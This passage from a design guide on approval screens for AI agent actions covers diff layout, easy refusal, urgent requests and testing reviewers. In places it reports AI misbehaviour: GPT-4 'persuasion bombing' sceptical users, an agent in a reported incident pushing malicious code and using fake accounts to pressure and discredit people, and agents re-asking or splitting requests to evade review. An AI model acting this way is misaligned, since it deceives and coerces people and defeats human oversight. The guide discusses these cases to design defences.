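Critical changes should come first, whatever file they are in. After them, related changes should appear together, such as code and its tests. In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 66% of reviewers wanted grouping by dependency or an order they could customise, and only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) discusses alternatives such as showing the largest change first, which would be a poor rule for approvals because the most dangerous edit to the billing settings replaces a single word.

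Collapsed changes sit behind a line that the reviewer can expand. Code should decide what to collapse, using written rules, and each line should give a count and a description that code can verify. For example, the line could be "212 files: only spacing changed", which the software can confirm by parsing both versions, but not "212 files: minor cleanup", which it can't confirm.

The screen should never collapse a critical change. Identical critical changes can share a line if it states their full effect, such as "40 people gain read access to 3 folders". A line with only "43 permission changes" would hide that effect. If the critical changes differ and there are too many to read, the software should send the request back for the agent to split up. The team has to decide how many is too many, because none of these studies gives a recommended number.

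A model shouldn't choose which changes to hide from the reviewer. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that picks out the parts of a large AI-written change that most need a person's attention. On 208 changes with a known problem, the tool's top five findings included a real defect only 9.8% of the time, though this was three times the rate of Meta's existing AI reviewer. Only 2.0% of the existing reviewer's comments were about security, compared with 19.1% of human reviewers' comments, so it would be especially unreliable for deciding whether to show a change to storage access. A model can still highlight changes on a screen that already shows every critical one.

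Splitting a request makes sense when a reviewer might reasonably approve one part and refuse another. The billing agent should have asked about the timeout and the storage access separately, so that refusing one didn't delay the other. But each split adds a prompt, and too many prompts cause the fatigue that the layout is meant to prevent. Splitting can also hide a harmful combination, so changes such as turning on detailed logging and sending the logs to an outside company belong in one request. When related changes must go in separate requests, each screen should list the others and show whether the reviewer has approved them.

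### Would a plain summary serve lay users better?

Old and new values mean little to someone who has never seen a settings file. One can reasonably argue that most people need a sentence in plain English, and that technical detail only gives them more to skip.

The best evidence for this comes from cryptocurrency wallets, whose owners must sign requests that often look like computer code. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) had 128 people decide whether to sign six simulated requests. Half saw a standard wallet screen with raw data. The others also saw a plain sentence about what they were allowing, with the important fields highlighted and a colour-coded risk warning. The second group identified risky requests better and found the work less demanding.

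This supports using plain language, but not necessarily having the agent write the summary. Qin and Duan's software decoded the transaction itself and wrote the sentence largely from rules and templates, so it didn't rely on a description from whoever wanted the signature. The study also compared the sentence with raw data that is much harder to read than "private -> public", and the coloured warnings may explain part of the effect. All the participants had used a wallet before, and 66% had a background in IT, so they weren't really lay users.

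In Hossain and colleagues' study, participants approved fewer bad requests each time the screen gave them more facts. But between the short description and the consequence view, the median time doubled and the workload score rose from 27.3 to 43.0. The participants were volunteers from social media, not professional reviewers, and people who put in that effort for 12 decisions in a study may not keep it up through a working day.

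People who understand a risky request may still approve it. In an earlier study by Qin and Duan, 30 people rated a request for unlimited spending as much riskier than one for limited spending (4.3 against 2.9 out of 5), but they signed the two at nearly the same rate (40% and 43%). Yan's participants, none of them software professionals, approved many actions beyond the assigned task even though the prompts described those actions in ordinary words.

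*Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) reviews research on security and privacy notices, and reports that labels can make information easier to reach while confusing terms and structure make it harder to understand. For a lay reviewer, "storage.access" should become "Who can open your billing files", and "private -> public" should become "Now: only your company. After: anyone with the link". The plain wording comes from the same diff as the technical names, which can sit one click away because the plain version already states the whole change.

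Most requests outside programming need little space. For the airport trip, the screen could quote the user's instruction, "Get me to the airport by nine", and below it show "Lounge pass, $25, charged to your Visa, no refunds". The agent's remark about the pass making the wait more comfortable would come last, under its own label.

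## Making rejection as easy as approval

A reviewer who notices that the billing request would make storage public still has to reject it. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes two minutes, some reviewers will approve the request and hope it does no harm. Much of the extra time comes from the design of the approval step, so the builder can remove that part.

### Counting the cost of a refusal

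Some of the extra effort of refusing comes from the interface. The software may put "Refuse" inside a menu, preselect "Approve" so that pressing Enter accepts, or require a written reason for refusals but not for approvals. It may also offer "don't ask again" only for approvals, so that reviewers can stop the prompts permanently only by saying yes.

Rejecting a request often causes more trouble after the click than the click itself does. The agent may stop with its work half finished or ask again in slightly different words, and a colleague who was waiting for the change may complain. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. Of the 107 people who answered its survey questions on permissions, 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

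To measure the work each answer takes, the builder follows both answers to one request until the task is in the state the reviewer wanted. The table shows how this might look for the billing request, where the reviewer wants the new timeout but not the public storage. It leaves out the time spent reading the original request, which is the same either way.

| Step | Approve | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
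| Open "More options" | None | 1 click, 2 s |
| Choose the answer | 1 click, 1 s | 1 click, 1 s |
| Write and submit a compulsory reason | None | 1 click, 21 s |
| Restart the agent with a new instruction | None | 2 clicks, 30 s |
| Wait while it redoes the timeout edit | None | 60 s |
| Read and approve the new request | None | 1 click, 10 s |
| Total | 1 click, 1 s | 6 clicks, 124 s |

Refusing may also have more immediate consequences for the reviewer. It delays the timeout change, and the reviewer may hear about that the same afternoon. If the reviewer approves, the task is finished at once, and the harm comes later and falls mostly on customers whose invoices are now public.

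A small calculation shows how much two minutes can matter. Let *q* be the chance, in the reviewer's estimation, that the storage change is harmful, *L* the part of the loss that would fall on the reviewer, and *F* the extra cost of refusing. A reviewer who considers only personal cost refuses when

q × L > F

Suppose the damage would take ten hours to repair, but the reviewer would do only 5% of that work, or 30 minutes. If *F* is 123 seconds, the reviewer refuses only if the chance of harm seems higher than about 7%. If a redesign cut *F* to 2 seconds, the threshold would drop to about 0.1%. The formula ignores any benefit from the action, which is reasonable here because nobody asked for public storage.

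A team that wants to compare how long approval and rejection take should time a few colleagues doing both on the same request. Comparing average times from the logs would be misleading, because the requests people reject are probably more complicated.

### Evidence from cookie banners

The best causal evidence on how people respond when refusing takes more effort comes from cookie banners, which ask a website's visitors to accept or reject tracking. Researchers can vary the buttons and see how the answers change.

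For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that showed consent pop-ups to 40 people in the United States as they browsed as usual. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse on a later page, but in 93% of interactions they never went past the first. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list, so they probably understood the pop-ups better than most people.

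A larger experiment found a smaller effect on consent. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners that 563 Americans saw on each new website. On sites the researchers assigned, participants rejected all cookies 24% of the time when every option was visible. Moving "reject all" into a settings menu cut that rate by 17.8 percentage points. In ordinary browsing, the same change cut the rejection rate by 9.4 points, from 14%.

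Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points, because some people closed the banner or chose individual settings instead. An approval step may not offer similar alternatives. If the agent can't continue without an answer, a reviewer who finds refusing too troublesome has little choice but to approve.

Colours and the order of the buttons mattered much less, changing acceptance by under four points. *Cookiescanner* (2023) describes two earlier studies that found no effect from highlighting a button in colour, though one of them found a strong effect when "decline" was a link instead of a button. A builder with limited time should therefore make "Refuse" a button on the first screen before adjusting its colour.

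Preselected answers can greatly increase acceptance. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz and colleagues (2019) tested cookie banners on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. Some banners listed cookie categories with a box for each. Among visitors who answered these, 83.55% accepted every category when the boxes were already ticked, compared with 0.16% when they weren't. Most visitors ignored the banner, so these figures describe a minority, but records from about three million users of a commercial banner service showed a similar gap (98.84% compared with 5.59%).

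Many people also expected refusal to have worse consequences than it did. Of 94 visitors who told Utz and colleagues what they thought "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site and another 17 expected parts of it to stop working. A reviewer may similarly worry that refusing one change will make the agent's whole task fail, so the approval screen should state what happens after a refusal.

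European regulators treat it as a legal problem when refusing takes more effort than accepting. In January 2022, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because visitors to their sites could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 popular websites in Britain in 2019 and found that only 12.6% let visitors reject all cookies in as few clicks as it took to accept them.

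Extra clicks to reject a request probably push workplace reviewers towards approval too. A reviewer wants the task finished and the request is in the way, as it is for a website visitor who wants to read the page.

The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Many people think tracking cookies are harmless, whereas a reviewer may be held responsible for a deleted database and so make more effort to refuse. But refusing cookies takes a few seconds, while refusing an agent can mean an afternoon's work. Cookie banners also have no right answer, so the experiments measured a change in consent, not in mistakes. Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Yan set out to vary how hard it was to refuse. An experiment that did so with planted test requests would be far more informative than another study of banners.

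### When the model argues back

A reviewer who doubts a request may ask the agent about it before refusing. The agent can then make refusal harder by defending its proposal.

Randazzo and colleagues studied this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the researchers recorded 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to check the model's answers. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics to support it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its original conclusion. It then used a wider mix of arguments, until the conversation resembled a sales pitch.

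*Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that the model produced large amounts of data and analysis that nobody had requested. The researchers called the whole pattern "persuasion bombing". In the Harvard Business Review, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The 72 may be those among the 244 who challenged the model.

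The study is better evidence about what GPT-4 wrote than about how it affected people. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds. Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business problem may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters more, because a model that defends a sound recommendation is doing nothing wrong. Newer agents sometimes back down, as one did in Yang and colleagues' case when it recounted its list of tasks.

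Reviewers should be able to refuse without first winning an argument. The "Refuse" button should stay visible while they ask questions, and the software should answer from records wherever it can. If a reviewer asks "Who could open these files?", it can list the people and groups with access. If only the agent can answer, its reply should appear under the same "not verified" label as its summary. The researchers likewise advise people to check a model's claims outside the chat.

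### Refusing one change and keeping the rest

The lower part of the billing request could look like this:

```
CRITICAL CHANGE
  storage.access       private -> public
                              [Approve]   [Refuse]

OTHER CHANGES
  timeout_seconds      10 -> 30
  log_level            debug -> info
                              [Approve]   [Refuse]

  [Change a value]     [Ask a question]

  If you refuse a change, that setting stays as it is
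  and the agent continues with the rest.
```

Approving everything takes two clicks, and so does refusing the storage change while approving the others. The buttons are the same size, and pressing Enter does nothing until the reviewer has chosen one. "Change a value" lets the reviewer keep the log level at "debug" without writing the agent a new instruction. Closing the window leaves the request unanswered. The software should display a message explaining this, because 52.2% of participants in Farronato and colleagues' study wrongly believed that closing a cookie banner meant refusing.

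Reviewers should have to give a reason for both approval and rejection, or for neither. If reasons are compulsory, reviewers will mostly enter something like "ok" on routine requests. It is better to offer a few one-click reasons after a rejection, such as "I didn't ask for this" or "Not now", and let the reviewer skip them.

#### Making partial approval safe

When a reviewer approves only part of a request, the software has to build a new action from the approved changes, compute its diff and bind the approval to that diff. It must also check that the approved changes work without the refused ones. For example, in code, an approved edit might call a function that a refused edit would have added. If the new action fails its tests, the software should send it back to the agent.

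Some changes are safe only when made together. Suppose an agent asks to copy old invoices to new storage and then delete the originals. A reviewer who refused the copy and approved the deletion would destroy the invoices. The software should offer such changes only as a single item, so someone has to write the rules for linking them. Where no such rules exist, it is safer to let the reviewer refuse the whole request and tell the agent which parts to resubmit.

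People may also rarely make detailed choices. In Nouwens and colleagues' experiment, only 17 of 1,280 answers accepted a specific selection of purposes or companies. Farronato and colleagues found that about 3% of choices were selective when the banner displayed all the main options. Reviewers may care more about storage access than about categories of cookie, but a screen with 40 pairs of buttons would still be a mistake. One pair for each critical change and one for everything else is probably enough.

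#### What happens after a refusal

A refusal should leave everything as it was before the request, including work the reviewer has already approved. The agent can then continue with any part of the task that doesn't depend on the refused change.

The agent also needs to know how much the reviewer has ruled out. One programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. The study recommends letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. For example, an agent told not to read a password file could still get the password some other way, unless the reviewer has ruled out anything that needs the password.

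For the billing service, the broader refusal could become a temporary rule that nothing may make these files public during this task. The software should apply the rule to the computed effects of each action, so that it also stops an agent that changes the storage with a command instead of editing the settings file. Some refusals can't be written as rules that ordinary code can test. An automated reviewer can try to apply those, but it will miss some violations.

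The agent shouldn't be able to repeat a refused request until it gets a yes. Suppose a reviewer approves a bad request 24.2% of the time, the rate Hossain and colleagues measured for their best interface. If each answer were independent, an agent that asked up to three times would get approval

1 − (1 − 0.242)³ ≈ 56%

of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a person who has refused once may be more alert, or higher, because the person may be tired of answering.

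To prevent this, the software can compare the effects of each new request with those the reviewer has already refused, and reject a match without showing it. A new summary or a longer justification doesn't make the request different, but a new instruction from the user or a relevant change in the files does. The comparison should also cover groups of actions. Otherwise an agent whose $480 refund was refused could issue ten refunds of $48, each small enough to avoid review. Reviewers sometimes refuse by mistake, so they should be able to reopen a refused request themselves.

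Software can promptly tell an annoyed colleague which changes went through and which didn't, though it can't do much about the annoyance. Managers can help by not judging reviewers on how many requests they approve.

### Slowing people down on purpose

A builder can make rejection easy and still slow down approval, so that people think before they accept an agent's proposal.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice.

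| When the AI chose the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Had to click, wait or choose first | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | Not applicable | 49% |

Friction reduced blind acceptance, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the wrong suggestion. It also didn't improve results overall. People made the best possible replacement on 33% of all questions with friction and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Friction helped when the suggestion was wrong, but seems to have made people do somewhat worse when it was right. It can still be worthwhile for an approval step, where accepting one bad action may do far more harm than rejecting several good ones.

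People tended to like and trust least the designs that helped them most against wrong suggestions. They also found the versions with friction more complex, but rated them only slightly lower on whether they would want to use the system often (an average of 3.62 out of 5, against 3.78 without friction), and that difference could be due to chance. Friction most clearly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking. With it, the rate at which they followed the wrong suggestion fell from 77% to 57%. For everyone else, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, which could also be due to chance.

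Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. In an approval step, those are the critical changes. A 30-second wait on each of ten critical requests a day takes five minutes in total, but on all 200 of an agent's actions it would take 100 minutes, and people would learn to look at something else while they waited.

Asking reviewers for a judgment first is probably more useful than a timer. Before showing the storage change, the screen could ask, "Who should be able to open the billing files?" A reviewer who answers "Only our company" and then sees "private -> public" has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the agent's account. This version is untested, and people who see such questions often may learn to answer them automatically.

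Any extra step should apply only to approval, or come before the reviewer chooses to approve or reject. Exceptions include cases where rejecting is riskier than approving, such as when it would block a security fix. Urgent requests need their own rules.

### Will people just refuse everything?

If refusing is easy, reviewers could reject anything they don't immediately understand, including legitimate actions, which would leave the agent unable to do much. The cookie experiments are somewhat reassuring. When Farronato and colleagues gave people equally accessible buttons, they still accepted all cookies 61% to 65% of the time. In Utz and colleagues' experiment, visitors who could accept or decline accepted more often than those who saw only a plain "Accept" link, though the links and buttons also looked different.

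However, people do approve less often when approval is the harder choice. When Farronato and colleagues moved "accept all" into the settings menu, acceptance fell by more than 40 percentage points. A builder who makes approval much harder than refusal should therefore expect many harmless requests to fail.

The risk also depends on who the reviewer is. Developers reviewing their own agents have a reason not to refuse everything, because that would hold up their own work. A security officer reviewing other people's agents gains nothing from an approval and may be blamed if it goes wrong. Refusing may already be easier for that reviewer, so people whose requests are refused need a quick way to appeal.

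Whether some extra refusals are acceptable depends largely on how much time each one wastes. Suppose that making refusal easier stops one more bad request but also causes people to refuse ten more good ones. If the bad action would have taken ten hours to repair and each wrong refusal wastes two minutes, the team saves 600 minutes and loses 20. If each wrong refusal wastes an hour, because the agent stops and someone has to restart the job, the team loses 600 minutes, which cancels the saving. Partial approval and a safe way to continue therefore matter even to a team that worries mainly about blanket refusal, because they make a mistaken refusal quick to correct.

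## Handling urgent requests

Refusing a request, or even taking a minute to read it, does more harm when something is already broken. It can also seem more harmful than it is because the agent's summary begins with the word "urgent". An approval step needs a fast route for real emergencies, but an agent shouldn't be able to trigger it through the wording of its request.

### Where the hurry comes from

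Urgency is real when waiting does damage, as in an outage that stops customers from paying. Organisational urgency comes from delivery dates and review quotas, which people set and could change. Claimed urgency exists only in the wording of the request or in something the agent has read, such as a seller's notice that a lounge pass will soon cost more.

All three discourage checking. If delay does damage worth D per minute and a check takes *t* minutes, the earlier rule for when checking is worth the effort becomes

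c + D × t < p × d × L

In a real emergency, delay does a lot of harm, so skipping a slow check can be sensible and making checks faster is very valuable. When the urgency comes from a delivery date, the reviewer personally bears the consequences of delay but little of the loss from approving a harmful action. Claiming that a request is urgent raises the reviewer's estimate of the harm from delay without changing the actual harm.

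Quotas can leave reviewers too little time to benefit from a good screen design. Volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took a median of 33 seconds per request with the consequence view. A reviewer who has an hour to clear 200 requests gets 18 seconds for each, about what the volunteers spent on the one-line prompt.

### Experiments with a countdown

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, everyone had 20 minutes. Some saw a timer for the whole session and another that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. When the 60 seconds ran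 out, the digits only turned red.

| Condition | Time per puzzle | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timers | 76 s | 41% |
| Advice first, timers | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first, no timers | 79 s | 36% |
| Own answer first, timers | 55 s | 44% |

The 18-point rise when the advice came first is unlikely to be chance. The smaller rise among people who answered before seeing the advice is much less certain. Average scores hardly fell in either group, because the AI was usually right, but scores among people without any AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

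The other experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase. Participants alternated between timed and untimed five-minute blocks. When the advice came first, they followed poor advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them. But they kept up the faster pace in untimed blocks that came after timed ones, which may have hidden part of the effect. If reviewers do the same, someone who has just dealt with an outage is a poor choice to review routine requests that evening.

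Specialists may be harder to rush into a wrong answer. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. A type of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. After seeing a wrong AI estimate, experts switched from the right side of that threshold to the wrong side 19 times in 280 with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it, or about 7% each time.

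With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a rise of several points. The experts did seem to lean on the AI more when the clock was running. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

reliance = distance moved from own estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate)

so an expert who first said 20%, saw the AI's 60% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown. Part of that could be noise, since a hurried second estimate will tend to land further from the first one whatever the AI recommends. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, which a 10-second clock imitates badly.

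Time pressure can reduce people's reliance on AI advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people usually followed an AI's advice less when they had less time to reconsider their answer after seeing it. In luggage-screening experiments, cutting the time for each X-ray from 9 seconds to 4.5 made people with automated advice perform worse if they got the advice before inspecting the image themselves, but not if they got it afterwards.

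One plausible explanation for these results is that people in a hurry keep the answer they already have. An approval request shows the reviewer the agent's answer from the start, so the less encouraging results are probably the relevant ones. They also strengthen the case for asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the proposal, although answering first took people 14 seconds longer per puzzle under the timers. The studies used a simulated AI and an image model for pathologists, so they cannot show whether pressure would have a stronger effect when a language model can argue for its answer.

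### Delivery pressure at work

*Let the Agent Do It?* draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and on a survey of 115. One interviewee said that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything." The agent generates the work, the interviewee tests it, and it ships if it runs. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined those causes, so the share due to deadlines alone is unknown.

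Of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. An urgent change to a live system is both risky and rushed, and it's hard to tell from these answers whether reviewers would check it more carefully because of the risk or less carefully because of the rush. The respondents were volunteers, found largely through professional contacts and social media. They were also describing their own habits, and people tend to remember themselves as more careful than they were.

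The study's warning about repeated approvals matters for software that turns past answers into future permissions, as some systems described earlier would. People told the interviewers that they clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired, used to the prompts, or needed to keep moving. A log records these approvals in the same way as considered ones. Suppose a developer approves 40 database commands in the week before a release but reads only three of them. A system trained on that week would predict that the developer will approve the next command too.

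A builder who wants software to learn rules from past approvals could exclude those given during an incident or too quickly for anyone to have read the request. The software should propose any new rule when the user isn't busy.

### Wearing people down

Repeating a request can be enough to get it approved. In September 2022, an intruder who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. Uber said this step initially blocked access, but the contractor eventually accepted one of the requests.

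The usual remedy is number matching. The login screen shows a number, and the person has to type it into their phone to approve the login. Someone who isn't logging in can't see the number, so they can no longer let an intruder in just by tapping "approve" out of fatigue. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for push approvals in its Authenticator app in 2023. An intruder can still try to talk the person into entering the number.

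Number matching wouldn't help much with an agent, because the reviewer usually did start the task and would have the number on the same screen. A closer equivalent is to make the reviewer type a value from the change itself, such as 2,318, the number of files that would become public, which forces them to find one important fact. This approach is untested, people may copy the number without thinking, and it would be very frustrating on anything but critical changes.

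Pressure can also seem to come from other people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well agents could solve cybersecurity challenges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

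The maintainer refused. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas had warned that the code was malicious, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, and the agent used another fake account to try to discredit him. His warning gave the maintainer a second opinion from someone who had examined the code, which a second approver is meant to provide. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reports that the case led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

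AISI cautions that it saw only a few events, under unusual conditions, and can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. It also found that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Asking the agent whether anyone would be hurt might not have helped. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the task was replayed in simulation, the model often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

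### A procedure for urgent requests

1. Take the agent's urgency wording out of the request.
2. Show a deadline only if a record the agent can't write to supports it.
3. If nobody answers in time, hold the request or refuse it.
4. Prepare reversible emergency actions in advance.
5. Require a second approver for irreversible actions.
6. Review every emergency approval afterwards.

Code can't reliably find urgency in free text. A search for "urgent" misses "customers are waiting", and a model that rewrites the summary may add mistakes. It's simpler to leave the agent's summary off the first screen and let the reviewer open it. The user's instruction stays as it is, because "before five o'clock" is part of what the user asked for.

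A deadline can come from a monitoring system, an incident that a colleague opened, or the expiry time of a booking. The software has to check who created the record, since an agent that is allowed to open incidents could declare its own emergency. For the lounge pass, the screen can show that the 18:00 deadline comes from the seller's page, so the user can decide how much to trust it. The screen should not include a decorative countdown, because Swaroop and colleagues' timers made people follow more bad advice even though running out of time had no consequences.

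The software should never treat a request as approved because nobody answered it. For most actions, it can hold the request and alert the next person on call while the agent does other work. Refusing the request is better if the action would be wrong by the time anyone answered, as with a message about an outage that has ended. The software should record this refusal as "no answer", so that the rule against repeating refused requests doesn't stop the agent from asking again.

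Sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous choice, as when an access key leaks at three in the morning. The team can deal with that by approving a few actions in advance, while nobody is under pressure:

| Emergency action | Limit | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the billing timeout | 60 seconds at most | Returns to the old value after 24 hours |
| Go back to the previous version of the service | Only a version that ran within the past week | Reinstall the newer version |
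| Disable a leaked access key | One key at a time | Issue a new key |

Reversible actions can still cause harm. A longer timeout keeps the service busy longer with each failing request, and disabling a key cuts off every program that uses it. The team should try each action on a test system before relying on it.

A second approver helps most when the two people judge separately. With Hossain and colleagues' consequence view, reviewers approved 24.2% of bad requests. If two reviewers each had that rate and their mistakes were independent, both would approve only about 6% of bad requests, but they would also approve fewer good ones, 74% instead of 86%. Two people reading the same screen during the same outage will make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. The second person should see the evidence before learning what the first one decided, and the software should accept an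 approval only from a known colleague's account, no matter how many strangers support the request.

The review of an emergency approval can wait until the next working day. Someone who wasn't involved checks that the emergency was real, that the action did only what was necessary, and that any temporary changes have been reversed. If a team finds 30 emergency approvals in a month and only 12 coincided with an incident, people are probably using the fast route to meet deadlines, and the ordinary route may be too slow. Punishing them could make them hesitate in the next real outage.

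### The billing service during an outage

Suppose the company that processes card payments slows down one evening and takes 20 seconds to respond. The billing service still times out after 10 seconds, so payments fail. The agent proposes its three edits with the summary "URGENT: customers can't pay. Approve now to restore billing."

Customers really can't pay, and a longer timeout really would help. The other two edits have nothing to do with it. The change to the log level, which was probably harmless on an ordinary day, would now discard details that engineers need to find the fault. The software can separate the edits like this:

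```
OUTAGE: 41% of card payments failing since 18:04      [A]

EMERGENCY ACTION, WITHIN THE TEAM'S LIMITS
  timeout_seconds      10 -> 30
  Can you undo it? Yes. The timeout returns to 10
  tomorrow at 18:12 unless someone keeps the change.

                              [Approve]   [Refuse]

WAITING FOR ORDINARY REVIEW: 2 changes, 1 critical
  storage.access       private -> public
  log_level            debug -> info

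[A] Payment monitor, 18:12
```

The person on call can approve the timeout change in a few seconds. Holding back the storage change does no harm, because making invoices public wouldn't help anyone pay.

Other emergencies need more reading, so the cost of delay matters. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median time was 17 seconds longer with the consequence view than with a one-line prompt. If an outage loses $200 a minute, that delay costs about $56. People using the consequence view also refused about another 6% of the good requests. If each wrong refusal prolongs the outage by two minutes, that adds an average of $24. But the share of bad requests that people approved fell by 31 percentage points. If a bad change costs $20,000, the consequence view saves money when more than about 1.3% of emergency requests are bad. These rates come from volunteers who had no outage to deal with, so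 the threshold is only a rough guide.

Waiting for a second approver is harder to justify. Suppose the agent proposes clearing a queue of stuck payments, which would destroy the only record of them. If one such proposal in ten is wrong and each mistake would cost $100,000, a second approver saves at most about $1,830 on average (10% × $100,000 × 18.3%), which is the cost of nine minutes of outage. It's worth waiting three minutes for a colleague on call to answer, but not half an hour for one to reach a computer. It would be better to have the agent copy the queue before clearing it, because the action could then be undone and wouldn't need a second approver.

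## Testing whether reviewers catch bad requests

A team can build every part of an approval step well and still not know from its ordinary records whether its reviewers refuse bad requests. Neither the approval rate nor reviewers' confidence shows how many bad requests were approved. An audit log shows who approved the storage change and when, but not whether that person studied the request. Even a year without incidents may only mean that few bad requests arrived, or that nobody has found the damage yet.

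To calculate an unsafe approval rate, a team needs a list of requests that reviewers should have refused, and none of these records contains one. Planted test requests provide that list. They are harmless imitations of bad requests, and whoever writes them records the correct decision in advance.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | Planted bad requests approved ÷ all planted bad requests answered |
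| Legitimate approval rate | A second person judges a random sample of real requests without seeing the first answer, then counts how many of the harmless, wanted ones the reviewer approved |
| Critical changes opened | Share of approvals in which the reviewer opened the details or evidence for every critical change |
| Decision time by size | Median time for requests with 1 change, 2 to 5, 6 to 20, and more |
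| Performance by position | Unsafe approval rate among a session's first 10 requests, the next 40, and the rest |

The first two measures show whether the step works. If it doesn't, the others help explain why. If reviewers take a median of 6 seconds over one change and 7 seconds over twenty, they can't be reading the longer requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for this pattern and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

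These explanatory measures are easy to distort. A reviewer can open a list without reading it, and if managers reward long decision times, reviewers will learn to wait before they click. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

### Threat images in airport scanners

Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that airport screeners get almost no feedback from real bags on whether they can spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test if they find too few of these images.

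Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport whose screeners found 88% of the threats that software inserted into X-ray images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% were rated unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share rated unrealistic was 65% when the software had placed the threat on loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it had placed the threat in a bag.

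Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats these screeners would find. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more inserted threats also do better on a certification test. The study didn't measure whether the inserted images make screeners better at finding real threats.

A planted approval request that is just a command to delete the billing database has the same weakness. Putting the bad change inside a long, ordinary request is more realistic. Some tests should still be simple, because people may stop looking carefully wherever they never find anything. The researchers give the same reason for continuing to use trays.

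### Phishing tests

Phishing tests resemble approval tests more closely, because people encounter them during other work. An employer sends its staff a fake scam email, and anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page of advice. The evidence that this makes people more careful is weak.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested how more than 14,000 employees of one company responded to phishing over 15 months. Advice about phishing didn't make employees more resistant, and those who received it failed later tests more often than those who didn't. But employees kept reporting scams throughout the study, and their reports helped the company detect new ones quickly.

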